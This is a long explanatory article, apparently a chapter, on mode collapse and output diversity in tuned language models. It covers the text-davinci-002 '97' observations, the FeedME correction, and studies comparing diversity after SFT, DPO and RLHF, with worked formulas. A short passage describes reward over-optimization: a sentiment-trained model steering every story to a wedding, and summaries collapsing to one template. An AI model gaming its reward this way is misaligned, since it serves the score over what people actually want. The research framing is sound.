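A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. At 1.4, a token that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes about 140 times as likely, and at 1.9 about 38 times. If tuning had only lowered the temperature, raising it should have restored the variety. janus found that 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, and that 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. A high temperature makes both sensible and senseless alternatives more likely, and at most points in a sentence the senseless ones vastly outnumber the sensible ones.

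janus also interrupted the reply midway with a line about people who naively take shadows for substance, then let the model continue. The model incorporated the line and still ended with the same closing sentence as before, word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors.

Some of this sameness is desirable. Suppose a user asks whether a rumor is true, and the model estimates a 70 percent chance that it is. A good assistant would answer "probably" every time, whereas a model that imitates web text might say yes 70 percent of the time and no otherwise. But few people who ask for a random number want to get 97 most of the time, so the number prompts are better evidence of a fault.

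### The correction

On November 19, 2022, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus changed the post's title but not its body, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever janus had blamed RLHF.

janus had spent months discussing the model's oddities with dozens of people, and none of them had objected to the premise. The mistake had also reached a much larger audience. In September 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog, had blamed "human feedback training" for a similar result. With the prompt used there, the favorite number was 63, at 36 percent.

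OpenAI's own announcement made the mistake easy to make. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) named RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and said that these models were now the default for customers. A footnote added that the versions customers got came from "a similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe later. People were still arguing about this in 2025, when the post *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* called it a "pretty definitive case of lying". A reply disagreed that OpenAI had explicitly lied, but granted that avoiding the error took careful reading and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear it up.

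janus also had a theoretical reason to suspect RLHF. A base model loses points in training whenever it is more confident than the text warrants, so unfounded certainty about the number 97 looked like the work of some other objective. A reward model scores one answer at a time and gives no credit for variety across answers.

### How FeedME differs from RLHF

OpenAI named the method behind text-davinci-002 in an index of its models that has since gone offline. According to the entry, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the method was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on samples from models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this FeedME, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands as "Feedback Made Easy". OpenAI did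 use RLHF, with PPO, to train the next model, text-davinci-003.

FeedME uses human judgments only to choose which samples go into the training set. The model then imitates those samples, as in any other supervised fine-tuning. It learns nothing from the excluded answers, whether they scored 6 or 1, and the training uses no reward model. RLHF trains the model on new answers it generates during training, so a habit that scores well can become more common and then be rewarded more often.

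Selecting samples can still narrow a model's outputs. For the part of the data that models wrote, FeedME aims at

new probability = sampling model's probability × chance of a 7 / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the dog names from the first section, with Max at 60 percent, Bella at 30 and Biscuit at 10, and suppose that labelers give Bella a 7 twice as often as the others. One round of selection only brings Bella level with Max, at 46 percent each. But if the tuned model then writes the samples for another round, the advantage doubles again, and after five rounds Bella has 93 percent.

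Repeated imitation of selected answers is enough to cause mode collapse, without a reinforcement learning algorithm, if nothing holds the model near its starting point. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) trained Meta's base model LLaMA-7B much as Lin and colleagues trained theirs, by repeated imitation of the answers that a reward model scored highest. With no KL penalty, the model gave very similar answers, which also earned the highest rewards. With a substantial penalty, the rewards were slightly lower, and the answers were barely more similar to one another than the base model's. OpenAI has not said how many rounds of this kind of training it used for text-davinci-002, or whether it applied a penalty.

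### The wedding parties

In the correction, janus still held that RLHF can cause mode collapse, on the strength of two other cases. Neither involves text-davinci-002.

The first is an anecdote janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there reasonably, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started a new one about a wedding.

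This is a vivid but limited example of over-optimization. The reward measured cheerfulness rather than which answer people preferred, and the team trained the model further than it had intended. The collapse also differed from text-davinci-002's. That model had separate stock answers for separate prompts, while the sentiment model ended up on the same subject from every prompt Christiano's team tried, all of which came from a collection of fiction.

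The second case is closer to ordinary RLHF. OpenAI had published samples from a summarizing model that it over-optimized against a reward model trained on human judgments. The summaries all followed one template, down to misspellings such as "postponees". This shows that RLHF can produce mode collapse when the optimization is strong enough, but neither case shows whether it does so at the strength used in a released product.

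### Comparing the three models

Once text-davinci-003 was available, outsiders could compare a model trained with FeedME to one trained with RLHF. A researcher at Conjecture did so in March 2023, in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The post used random-number prompts again and measured the entropy of the model's next token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. Entropy is high when the probability is spread out and zero when one token is certain. With logarithms to base 2, an even spread over the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If 97 gets 70 percent and the other numbers share the rest evenly, the entropy is 2.9 bits. OpenAI's service did not reveal the probability of every token, so the post added error bars to show how high the entropy could be if the unseen remainder were spread evenly.

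text-davinci-002 did collapse on both of the prompts taken from janus, which confirms the original observation. On the first of them, text-davinci-003 showed no such collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two tuned models.

The researcher also tried to reproduce the lawyer story with davinci. Somebody left in six of ten continuations, and the text fell into a loop in three. This suggests the ending was partly a natural way for the story to go. But the researcher ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a token that was twice as likely as another ten times as likely, so the test is weak evidence of how varied davinci's output is at its normal setting.

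Two of the four number prompts were computer sessions, one in Python and one in a command shell. janus had already reported that a Python session was the way to get a flat distribution from text-davinci-002, so these prompts were unlikely to show a collapse. The researcher also reworded them as questions and still found no collapse. Four prompts about random numbers are still limited evidence for a claim about RLHF in general, and the researcher warned in the post that it wasn't possible to test every prompt.

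The post's theoretical argument was that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to the base model, so their entropies can't differ much, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used keeps the model close to its SFT version, whose outputs may already be narrow. The penalty's limit on the change in entropy may also be very loose, as the post acknowledged. GPT-4's technical report, published after the post, showed an RLHF model with lower-entropy answers, as a late addition to the post conceded.

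Readers raised two main objections. One was that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002, a later model trained on both prose and code. The researcher accepted this and redid the main comparison with code-davinci-002. It gave the lowest entropy on one further prompt, but text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number. The researcher admitted that this made the result weaker than hoped.

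The other objection was that the entropy of one token can miss the sameness people notice. A model might vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding. The reader who raised this had been generating Japanese-style verse and found that text-davinci-002 changed subject and form easily, while everything from text-davinci-003 read like a greeting card. To that reader, davinci seemed the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 the least. The researcher had tried to measure similarity of meaning with OpenAI's embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts should lie close together. But the embeddings placed similar answers far apart, and the researcher gave up on the attempt.

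*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003's answers varied extremely little even when each was a single token. The researchers gave nine models multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, including on subjects that divide Americans. Its answers on approval of Joe Biden were nearly unanimous. The same model can evidently spread its probability over random numbers and put nearly all of it on one political opinion, so neither test establishes how varied its output is overall.

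### Did FeedME copy its habits from RLHF models?

RLHF may still have been an indirect cause, despite the correction. One reader of the correction had asked Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, which models generated FeedME's highly rated samples. He answered "A mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models. If RLHF had already given some of those models a favorite number, text-davinci-002 could have learned it through SFT on their samples.

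Nobody outside OpenAI could check this. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human demonstrations, or earlier products of FeedME. The Conjecture researcher argued that the lack of collapse in text-davinci-003 counts against the idea, because it suggests that samples from RLHF models are varied. But text-davinci-003 came later and can't have produced the samples. An earlier RLHF model, with a different reward model or a weaker penalty, might have behaved differently.

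The mode collapse in text-davinci-002 was real, but its cause remains unknown. janus noted that code-davinci-002 predicted random numbers much as davinci did, which suggests that the strong preference for 97 came from the tuning and not from the newer base model. The human demonstrations, the selection of top-rated samples and the models that wrote those samples are all possible causes. The evidence doesn't support blaming RLHF for the preference, though RLHF could have had an indirect role.

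The original attribution to RLHF has persisted. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on gwern.net, introduces the loss of variety as a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF" and lists trouble with random numbers as a symptom, although it also mentions instruction tuning as a cause. OpenAI began withdrawing code-davinci-002 in March 2023, which left outsiders without the base model they needed for a proper comparison. Later studies, including *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each training step instead.

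## Does preference tuning reduce diversity? The answer depends on the measure

General measures of diversity can also give conflicting results, as the random-number and opinion tests did for text-davinci-003. Depending on the measure, a preference-tuned model can be less varied than its SFT version, about as varied, or more varied.

### Ways of measuring diversity

Most studies give a model the same prompt several times and compare the answers. The simplest method counts distinct word sequences. "The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain four two-word sequences but only three distinct ones, because "the cat" appears twice. Long texts repeat common words more, so researchers usually correct for length. This method only detects differences in wording, so "the film was dull" and "that movie felt boring" count as entirely different.

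To get closer to meaning, researchers compare the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. The diversity of a set of answers is then

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

where cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A less common method uses a model trained to recognize when one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counts a set of answers as more diverse if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications.

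Any of these can measure variety within one prompt or across prompts. If a model suggests lasagna every time someone asks for a dinner idea, it lacks variety within that prompt. A model lacks variety across prompts if it opens every answer with the same sentence, whatever the subject.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on wording were reliable for well-written sentences but often failed to detect genuine diversity among poor ones. Measures based on content worked for both. This matters for any comparison with a base model, because a base model's answers are often poor.

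The kind of variety people want also depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. The answer should never vary when someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but if they ask for any Spanish-speaking country, naming a different one counts as a meaningful difference. Two answers to "How many divisors does 196 have?" should give the same number but could reach it by different methods. Two riddles should differ in their creative elements, not just their vocabulary.

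To test these definitions, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to 22 people. Half of the people saw the definition for the type of request, and half judged for themselves whether the answers were meaningfully different. The two groups largely agreed. AI judges given the definitions also matched the unaided group closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and about 0.65 for vocabulary. The judges' advantage came mostly from requests with checkable answers. For creative writing, their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embeddings. Each type had only 15 pairs, so these figures are rough.

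### SFT against RLHF on Reddit summaries

The best-known early comparison of SFT and RLHF is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and applied RLHF to the SFT model, using PPO and a KL penalty. The SFT and RLHF models each wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts.

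RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied in word sequences and embeddings, but the measure based on contradictions and implications showed no meaningful difference. Across summaries of different posts, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model. OPT, a second family of models, showed the same pattern at several sizes.

Some narrowing within a prompt is harmless, since good summaries of one post should say roughly the same thing. Narrowing across posts is more concerning, because the posts are about different things. Kirk and colleagues considered the narrowing across posts the first rigorous evidence that RLHF itself causes this kind of mode collapse. They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, those summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and embeddings.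 The reward model's scoring alone therefore can't explain the narrowing across posts, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

In theory, the KL penalty should preserve variety, and it did for Mukobi and colleagues. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries got worse and varied less for a given prompt. The researchers had no explanation for this. The theory is evidently a poor guide to the effect of any particular setting of the penalty.

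This result is for summarization only, though later papers often cite the study as showing that RLHF reduces diversity in general. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, were part of the reason, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort the comparison. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in this test had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so its outputs may have been narrow already.

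The study also measured how well each method generalizes to inputs unlike its training data, using GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference answers. RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles. Neither model had trained on news, and their scores fell by similar amounts there. With general instructions, RLHF generalized much better than SFT on the hardest test, where each request contained several steps. On an easier set of unfamiliar instructions, the two models' scores again fell by about the same amount, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons with SFT grew by about 3.5 percentage points. RLHF therefore gave better answers throughout, but it clearly generalized better only when the new requests were very different from the training data.

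Kirk and colleagues concluded that current methods trade variety for generalization, and suggested that SFT may suit tasks that need many different outputs, such as writing stories. That advice assumes enough of the SFT model's extra variety is useful.

### Counting only the usable answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, give an example of how much quality matters. They took open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled ten answers to each from the Llama 3 8B base model and ten from Meta's Instruct version. The base model's ten answers had 8.13 distinct meanings on average, compared with 2.58 for the Instruct model's. But a reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the Instruct model's. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it is weak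 evidence about preference tuning specifically. It also doesn't show how many of the base model's distinct meanings came from good answers.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine the two questions in one measure, effective semantic diversity:

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct meanings among valid outputs / number of all outputs

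An invalid output adds nothing to the top of the fraction, and neither does a repeat.

Their main test used programs, because a computer can check a program's validity and meaning without an AI judge. They took 108 programming competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only the input format. For example, one prompt was a request for a function that processes a list of four-number tuples, with no mention of what to calculate. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned identical results on all the test inputs.

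Shypula and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions tuned with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, including the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 families. They repeated the comparisons with three styles of prompt and reported the differences as effect sizes. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.8 counts as large.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models scored lower than SFT models on three measures of diversity: embedding diversity (effect size −1.86), variety in program structure (−1.30) and variety in word sequences (−0.83). They scored higher on effective semantic diversity (+0.77). Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive than the SFT models'.

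An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. Two models each write 32 programs for the same prompt. Model A produces 8 valid programs, two of which do the same thing, so it has 7 distinct behaviors. Model B produces 28 valid programs. Fifteen of them add up the numbers and the other 13 each do something different, so it has 14 distinct behaviors. Suppose the embedding distance is 0.1 between two valid programs and 0.3 for any pair that includes a broken one, since code can break in many ways.

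| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs out of 32 | 8 | 28 |
| Average embedding distance, all programs | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 7/32 = 22% | 14/32 = 44% |
| Pairs of valid programs that behave differently | 96% | 72% |

Model A has more embedding diversity because most of its programs are broken in different ways. Model B produces twice as many usable ideas, but two valid programs picked at random from Model B are much more likely to share the same idea than two from Model A.

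The last row compares pairs because the percentage of distinct programs falls as the sample grows, even if a model's tendencies stay the same. Shypula and colleagues switched to comparing pairs after noticing this. Here, 7 of Model A's 8 valid programs are distinct, or 88 percent, against 14 of Model B's 28, or 50 percent. If Model B had produced each of its 14 behaviors exactly twice, those percentages would not change, but 96 percent of its pairs would differ, the same as for Model A.

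### How much of the gain comes from preference tuning?

In the programming test, the gain in effective diversity was clearer for some methods than for others. The effect size was 0.39 from SFT to DPO alone, which was not statistically significant, and 2.49 from SFT to the models that Shypula and colleagues class as reinforcement learning. Those models are final versions of Tülu 3, which were trained with RLVR as well as DPO, so preference tuning may not account for the whole gain.

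But RLVR is probably not the main cause of the gain, because the final versions were no more diverse than the DPO versions by this measure. DPO may have helped Tülu 3 more than Tülu 2, and the DPO average includes Tülu 2 models while the reinforcement learning average does not. The safest reading is that DPO did not reduce the number of different working programs a user would get from 32 attempts, and probably increased it in some models.

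The programming measure also has flaws. It exaggerates diversity by treating two programs as different in meaning if one returns a list and the other returns the same numbers as a tuple, though few people would call those different ideas. It can understate diversity by missing differences that show up only on inputs outside the tests. Neither flaw obviously favors one kind of training, but a model that varies its output format more would score too high.

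### The story results are weaker

Shypula and colleagues also had the models write stories from 100 creative-writing prompts. There is no way to run a story, so gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored both the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. For each pair, they calculated

effective difference = quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

with every score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their statistical summary reports that effective diversity was higher after DPO than after SFT, with a large effect size of 0.96. It also reports that preference tuning increased the variety of word sequences in stories, the opposite of its effect on programs.

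The raw scores do not show the same gain in effective diversity. In twelve direct comparisons of an SFT model with its DPO version, covering four pairs of models and three prompt styles, DPO scored higher in six and lower in six, and both averaged 16.9 out of 100. The table shows the largest Llama 3.1 models, averaged over the three prompt styles.

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
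|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 50 | 66 | 15.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 62 | 55 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 91 | 26 | 18.1 |

DPO halved the difference between stories and raised their quality by almost half. Because the formula multiplies the quality of both stories, these changes nearly cancel out, and effective diversity stayed about the same. But users would have noticed a large change, from varied and often mediocre stories to good ones that resemble each other. Someone who gives variety more weight than the formula does would call this a loss.

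Meta's own chat models did worse, with all four scoring below their base models for effective diversity. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 7.5, half its base model's score. Its quality score fell from 69 to 36 when the prompt included examples, so the prompts may have contributed to the poor results. But the story results as a whole don't support a general claim that preference tuning increases usable variety.

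The AI judge is another weakness. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* found that an AI judge agreed with people about 81 percent of the time on which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. Those were short sentences built around given concepts, which are easier to compare than stories, and the results of Jain and colleagues suggest that AI judges are less reliable on creative writing. A consistent bias would be worse than random mistakes, which would mostly add noise. If gpt-4.1-mini is biased toward the polished style that preference tuning encourages, it will inflate tuned models' quality scores, and the formula will count that bias twice.

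### What a quality filter can hide

Even an accurate judge has to apply some standard of quality. Suppose that a tenth of readers love bleak endings, and both the preference data and the judge reflect the other nine tenths. If preference tuning removes the bleak endings, effective diversity shows no loss, because the judge rates those endings poorly, even though some readers have lost endings they loved. The more closely the judge's standard matches the preferences used in training, the less the measure can detect what training removed.

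The programming test largely avoids this problem, because a program that crashes is useless to nearly everyone. It is therefore the stronger half of the study, but it is less relevant to complaints about chatbots, which are usually about advice, opinions and writing.

The result also depends on how many answers someone is willing to sort through. Model A in the invented example produced 8 valid programs with one repeat, which is about what we would expect from a model that samples evenly from 28 behaviors. If it generated 28 valid programs, it would show about 18 distinct behaviors, more than Model B's 14. That would take about 112 attempts, but a computer can discard the 84 broken programs with very little computation. A company generating synthetic training data might therefore prefer Model A, while someone who asks a chatbot for three ideas would be better off with Model B.

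### Does the longer answer contain what the shorter ones said?

A tuned model's answers can also become more alike because each one includes more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether alignment had replaced variety between separate answers (distributional pluralism) with several reasonable views within one answer (Overton pluralism). Both terms come from earlier work.

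One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed subjects and 50 open-ended questions from online forums and similar sources. It sampled five answers per question and measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share divided by the number of distinct stems in the two combined. On the disputed questions, similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were eleven times as long. Longer answers share more common words, which could account for some of the increase. Length can't account for all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike, at 0.45.

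GPT-4 then rated how completely each chat answer covered the information in a base model's answer, and how helpful the base model's answer was. Base answers containing a lot that the chat answer left out were usually unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of JSON data. The chat answers included most of what the helpful base answers said. On the disputed questions, the base model usually argued either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently.

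For this kind of question, much of the apparent loss of diversity came from dropping unhelpful answers and combining the useful ones. Some of the narrowing didn't require training. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model a prompt with example answers, its answers became more helpful and also more alike. Similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones. Some of the base model's variety had apparently come from failing to infer what kind of answer was expected.

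This explanation works only if answers can be combined. A survey of arguments about the gender pay gap can include both sides, but a short story can't include every possible ending, and a user who asks for one dog name will get only one. The explanation also concerns what a single reader learns. If a million people ask the same question, each may get a balanced answer, but all the answers may make the same points. The study also relied on GPT-4 to judge which of the missing information was helpful, so losing an unusual view that GPT-4 wrongly rated unhelpful wouldn't count as a loss. Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, so the study can't show which of them caused the change.

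*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separated the training stages and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the variety of individual tokens differently from the variety of whole outputs. The next section covers newer studies of models such as Olmo 3, which compare the stages in much more detail.

### Models can also be too varied

All of the measures so far treat more diversity as better, at least among good answers. But if a model is standing in for a population, say by simulating the respondents to a survey, it can be too varied as well as too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a paper from September, compare models with people directly. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

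collision probability = Σ p²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. One divided by this number gives the effective number of choices, which is 10 for ten equally likely answers. The dog names from the first section start at 60, 30 and 10 percent, so the collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, or about 2.2 effective choices. After tuning with a weak penalty, when Bella has 96 percent, it is 0.92, or about 1.1 effective choices.

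The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. The dog-name example would have this ratio if its starting percentages were the human ones. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's, which is called over-dispersion.

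Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models that Google and Alibaba had already post-trained, using questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 (more varied than human programmers) to 1.64 (more uniform). Post-trained models can therefore be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the task.

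They then fine-tuned the models on human answers, using SFT. With enough data, the ratios moved toward 1 from both sides. Part of the reason is mathematical. The difference between the two collision probabilities can never exceed the square root of a KL divergence:

|human collision probability − model collision probability| ≤ √KL(human answers ‖ model)

SFT on human answers trains a model to reduce the KL divergence on the right, so a model that learns the human distribution well enough must also end up with about as much variety as people's answers have. But SFT doesn't always preserve diversity, because it moves a model toward the variety in its training data. If one chatbot wrote all of the examples, the model moves toward that chatbot's variety instead of people's.

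Skobelev and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results can't show whether tuning caused the uniform survey answers. But the bound does show that the two methods differ. Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that score well, not to match a human distribution, so even a perfectly trained model could give far less varied answers than the people whose preferences it learned.

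## Which training stage reduces diversity, and why

In the most detailed comparison of training stages so far, SFT reduced diversity more than preference tuning did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version, across 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values.

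The 13 versions are the base model and three lines of descendants. The Think and Instruct lines each have a version after SFT, one after DPO and a final one after reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The reinforcement learning in all three lines is mostly RLVR, so DPO is the only preference tuning in the table below. The table shows the change in embedding diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. It covers only final answers, not the reasoning that Think models write first.

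| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both ended with just over a third of the base model's diversity, and DPO did not cause most of the loss in either line.

The Allen Institute trained the Instruct SFT model from the Think SFT model, which had 38 percent of the base model's diversity left. After the second round of SFT, the model had 62 percent. SFT therefore greatly reduced diversity in one round and raised it in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT always reduces diversity.

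DPO looks more important when we measure its effect as a share of the diversity that remained before it. It removed 23 of the Instruct model's remaining 62 points, or 37 percent, but only about a tenth of the Think model's remaining diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT had already made Think so uniform that DPO could reduce its diversity only a little further.

DPO's effect on diversity also varied widely between tasks. It cut the Instruct model's diversity by about two thirds on two sets of news summaries, but hardly changed it on requests from real chatbot users. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, diversity rose. An AI judge also rated the news summaries much better after DPO. It preferred them to the reference summaries about 95 percent of the time on both sets, up from 20 percent on one and 52 percent on the other. Some of the lost diversity had therefore probably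 come from bad summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, diversity fell by a quarter and quality did not improve.

### What the other two lines add

RL-Zero's 93 percent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely reduces diversity, because most of these models had changed little in other ways too, and training that barely changes a model's answers will also preserve their variety. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final Think model. The AI judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

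In the Instruct line, the same kind of training did narrow answers to mathematics problems. Diversity on GSM8K fell by 37 percent of the base model's level during the final stage, nearly as much as the 39 percent it had lost by the end of SFT. Someone who compared only the base and final models could easily have blamed preference tuning for the loss, although DPO had raised diversity on the same problems.

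In stories, wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. The final Think model used far more varied word sequences than the base model (0.80 versus 0.23), but its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern with Tülu 3, whose stories became better and more alike.

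Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more uniform. They made the Think models skip the reasoning and concluded that this did not restore diversity, but their results are more mixed. The final Think model's diversity stayed about the same on most tasks, but it doubled on Reddit summaries, from 0.161 to 0.323, and also rose on both sets of news summaries. The summaries got worse on all three datasets, and on Reddit the judge preferred the model's summaries only 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38 percent. The extra diversity may therefore have come mostly from failed summaries.

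The study covers one model family at one size, so other models may behave differently. It also used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing.

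### Wrong answers removed, or right answers narrowed?

A model that stops making varied mistakes will look less diverse without having lost anything useful. To estimate how much of the loss came from this, Karouzos and colleagues took six tests with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. Unlike effective semantic diversity, which rises when a model produces more valid answers, this method measures only how much the correct answers differ from each other.

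On GSM8K, for example, diversity among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. Diversity among correct answers fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for 70 percent of the loss (0.085 / 0.121), and the removal of wrong answers accounts for the other 30 percent.

The table shows how much of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers. It gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues state, some of which differ from the ones we get by applying this subtraction to their published averages, and it gives ours alongside.

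| Test | Share stated in the study | Think, by subtraction | Instruct, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% | not calculated | 10% |

The largest disagreement is over MBPP. Subtraction also gives 38 percent there, but as the share of the Instruct model's diversity loss that came from removing wrong answers, so the study may have swapped the two shares. Either way, most of the loss on IFEval and in mathematics was real narrowing among correct answers, and nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from removing wrong ones.

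The HumanEval result is weak evidence because the base model solved only 14 percent of the 164 problems in 16 attempts each, so its correct answers come from at most about 23 problems. More generally, a base model's correct answers come mostly from problems that are easy for it, while a tuned model's come from a wider range. The comparison therefore can't fully separate a change in the model from a change in which problems are solved.

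Narrowing among correct answers can matter even in mathematics, where they all give the same number. Variety helps when someone samples many answers and takes the most common one, since repeated copies of one attempt add no information. Two of the models, RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning switched off, each got about 49 percent of the algebra problems right in one attempt. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

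### Few sources of SFT examples

Karouzos and colleagues think diversity dropped sharply during Think SFT because of the training data. The 2.3 million examples contained reasoning and answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that imitates two similar models will tend to give the same narrow range of answers. The Instruct examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

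The higher diversity after Instruct SFT fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove it. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and added function calls, in which a model sends a request to another program. Some of the recovery may have come simply from retraining a model that had become too uniform. To isolate the effect of the number of sources, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with answers from two teachers and others with answers from many. Karouzos and colleagues recommend this experiment as future work.

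If a narrow source can explain the loss of diversity during SFT, it could also explain some of the loss during DPO. Most of Olmo 3's preferred answers came from one large Qwen 3 model. DPO on those pairs pushes Olmo 3 toward the Qwen model's answers, so part of the 23-point drop in the Instruct line could come from the source of the answers rather than from training on comparisons. The study can't separate these two causes.

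The two lines also ended up with similar diversity despite their different SFT data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply diversity fell, but not its final level. The similarity could be a coincidence, since there were only two lines and one descended from the other.

### Diversity loss when SFT is the only training

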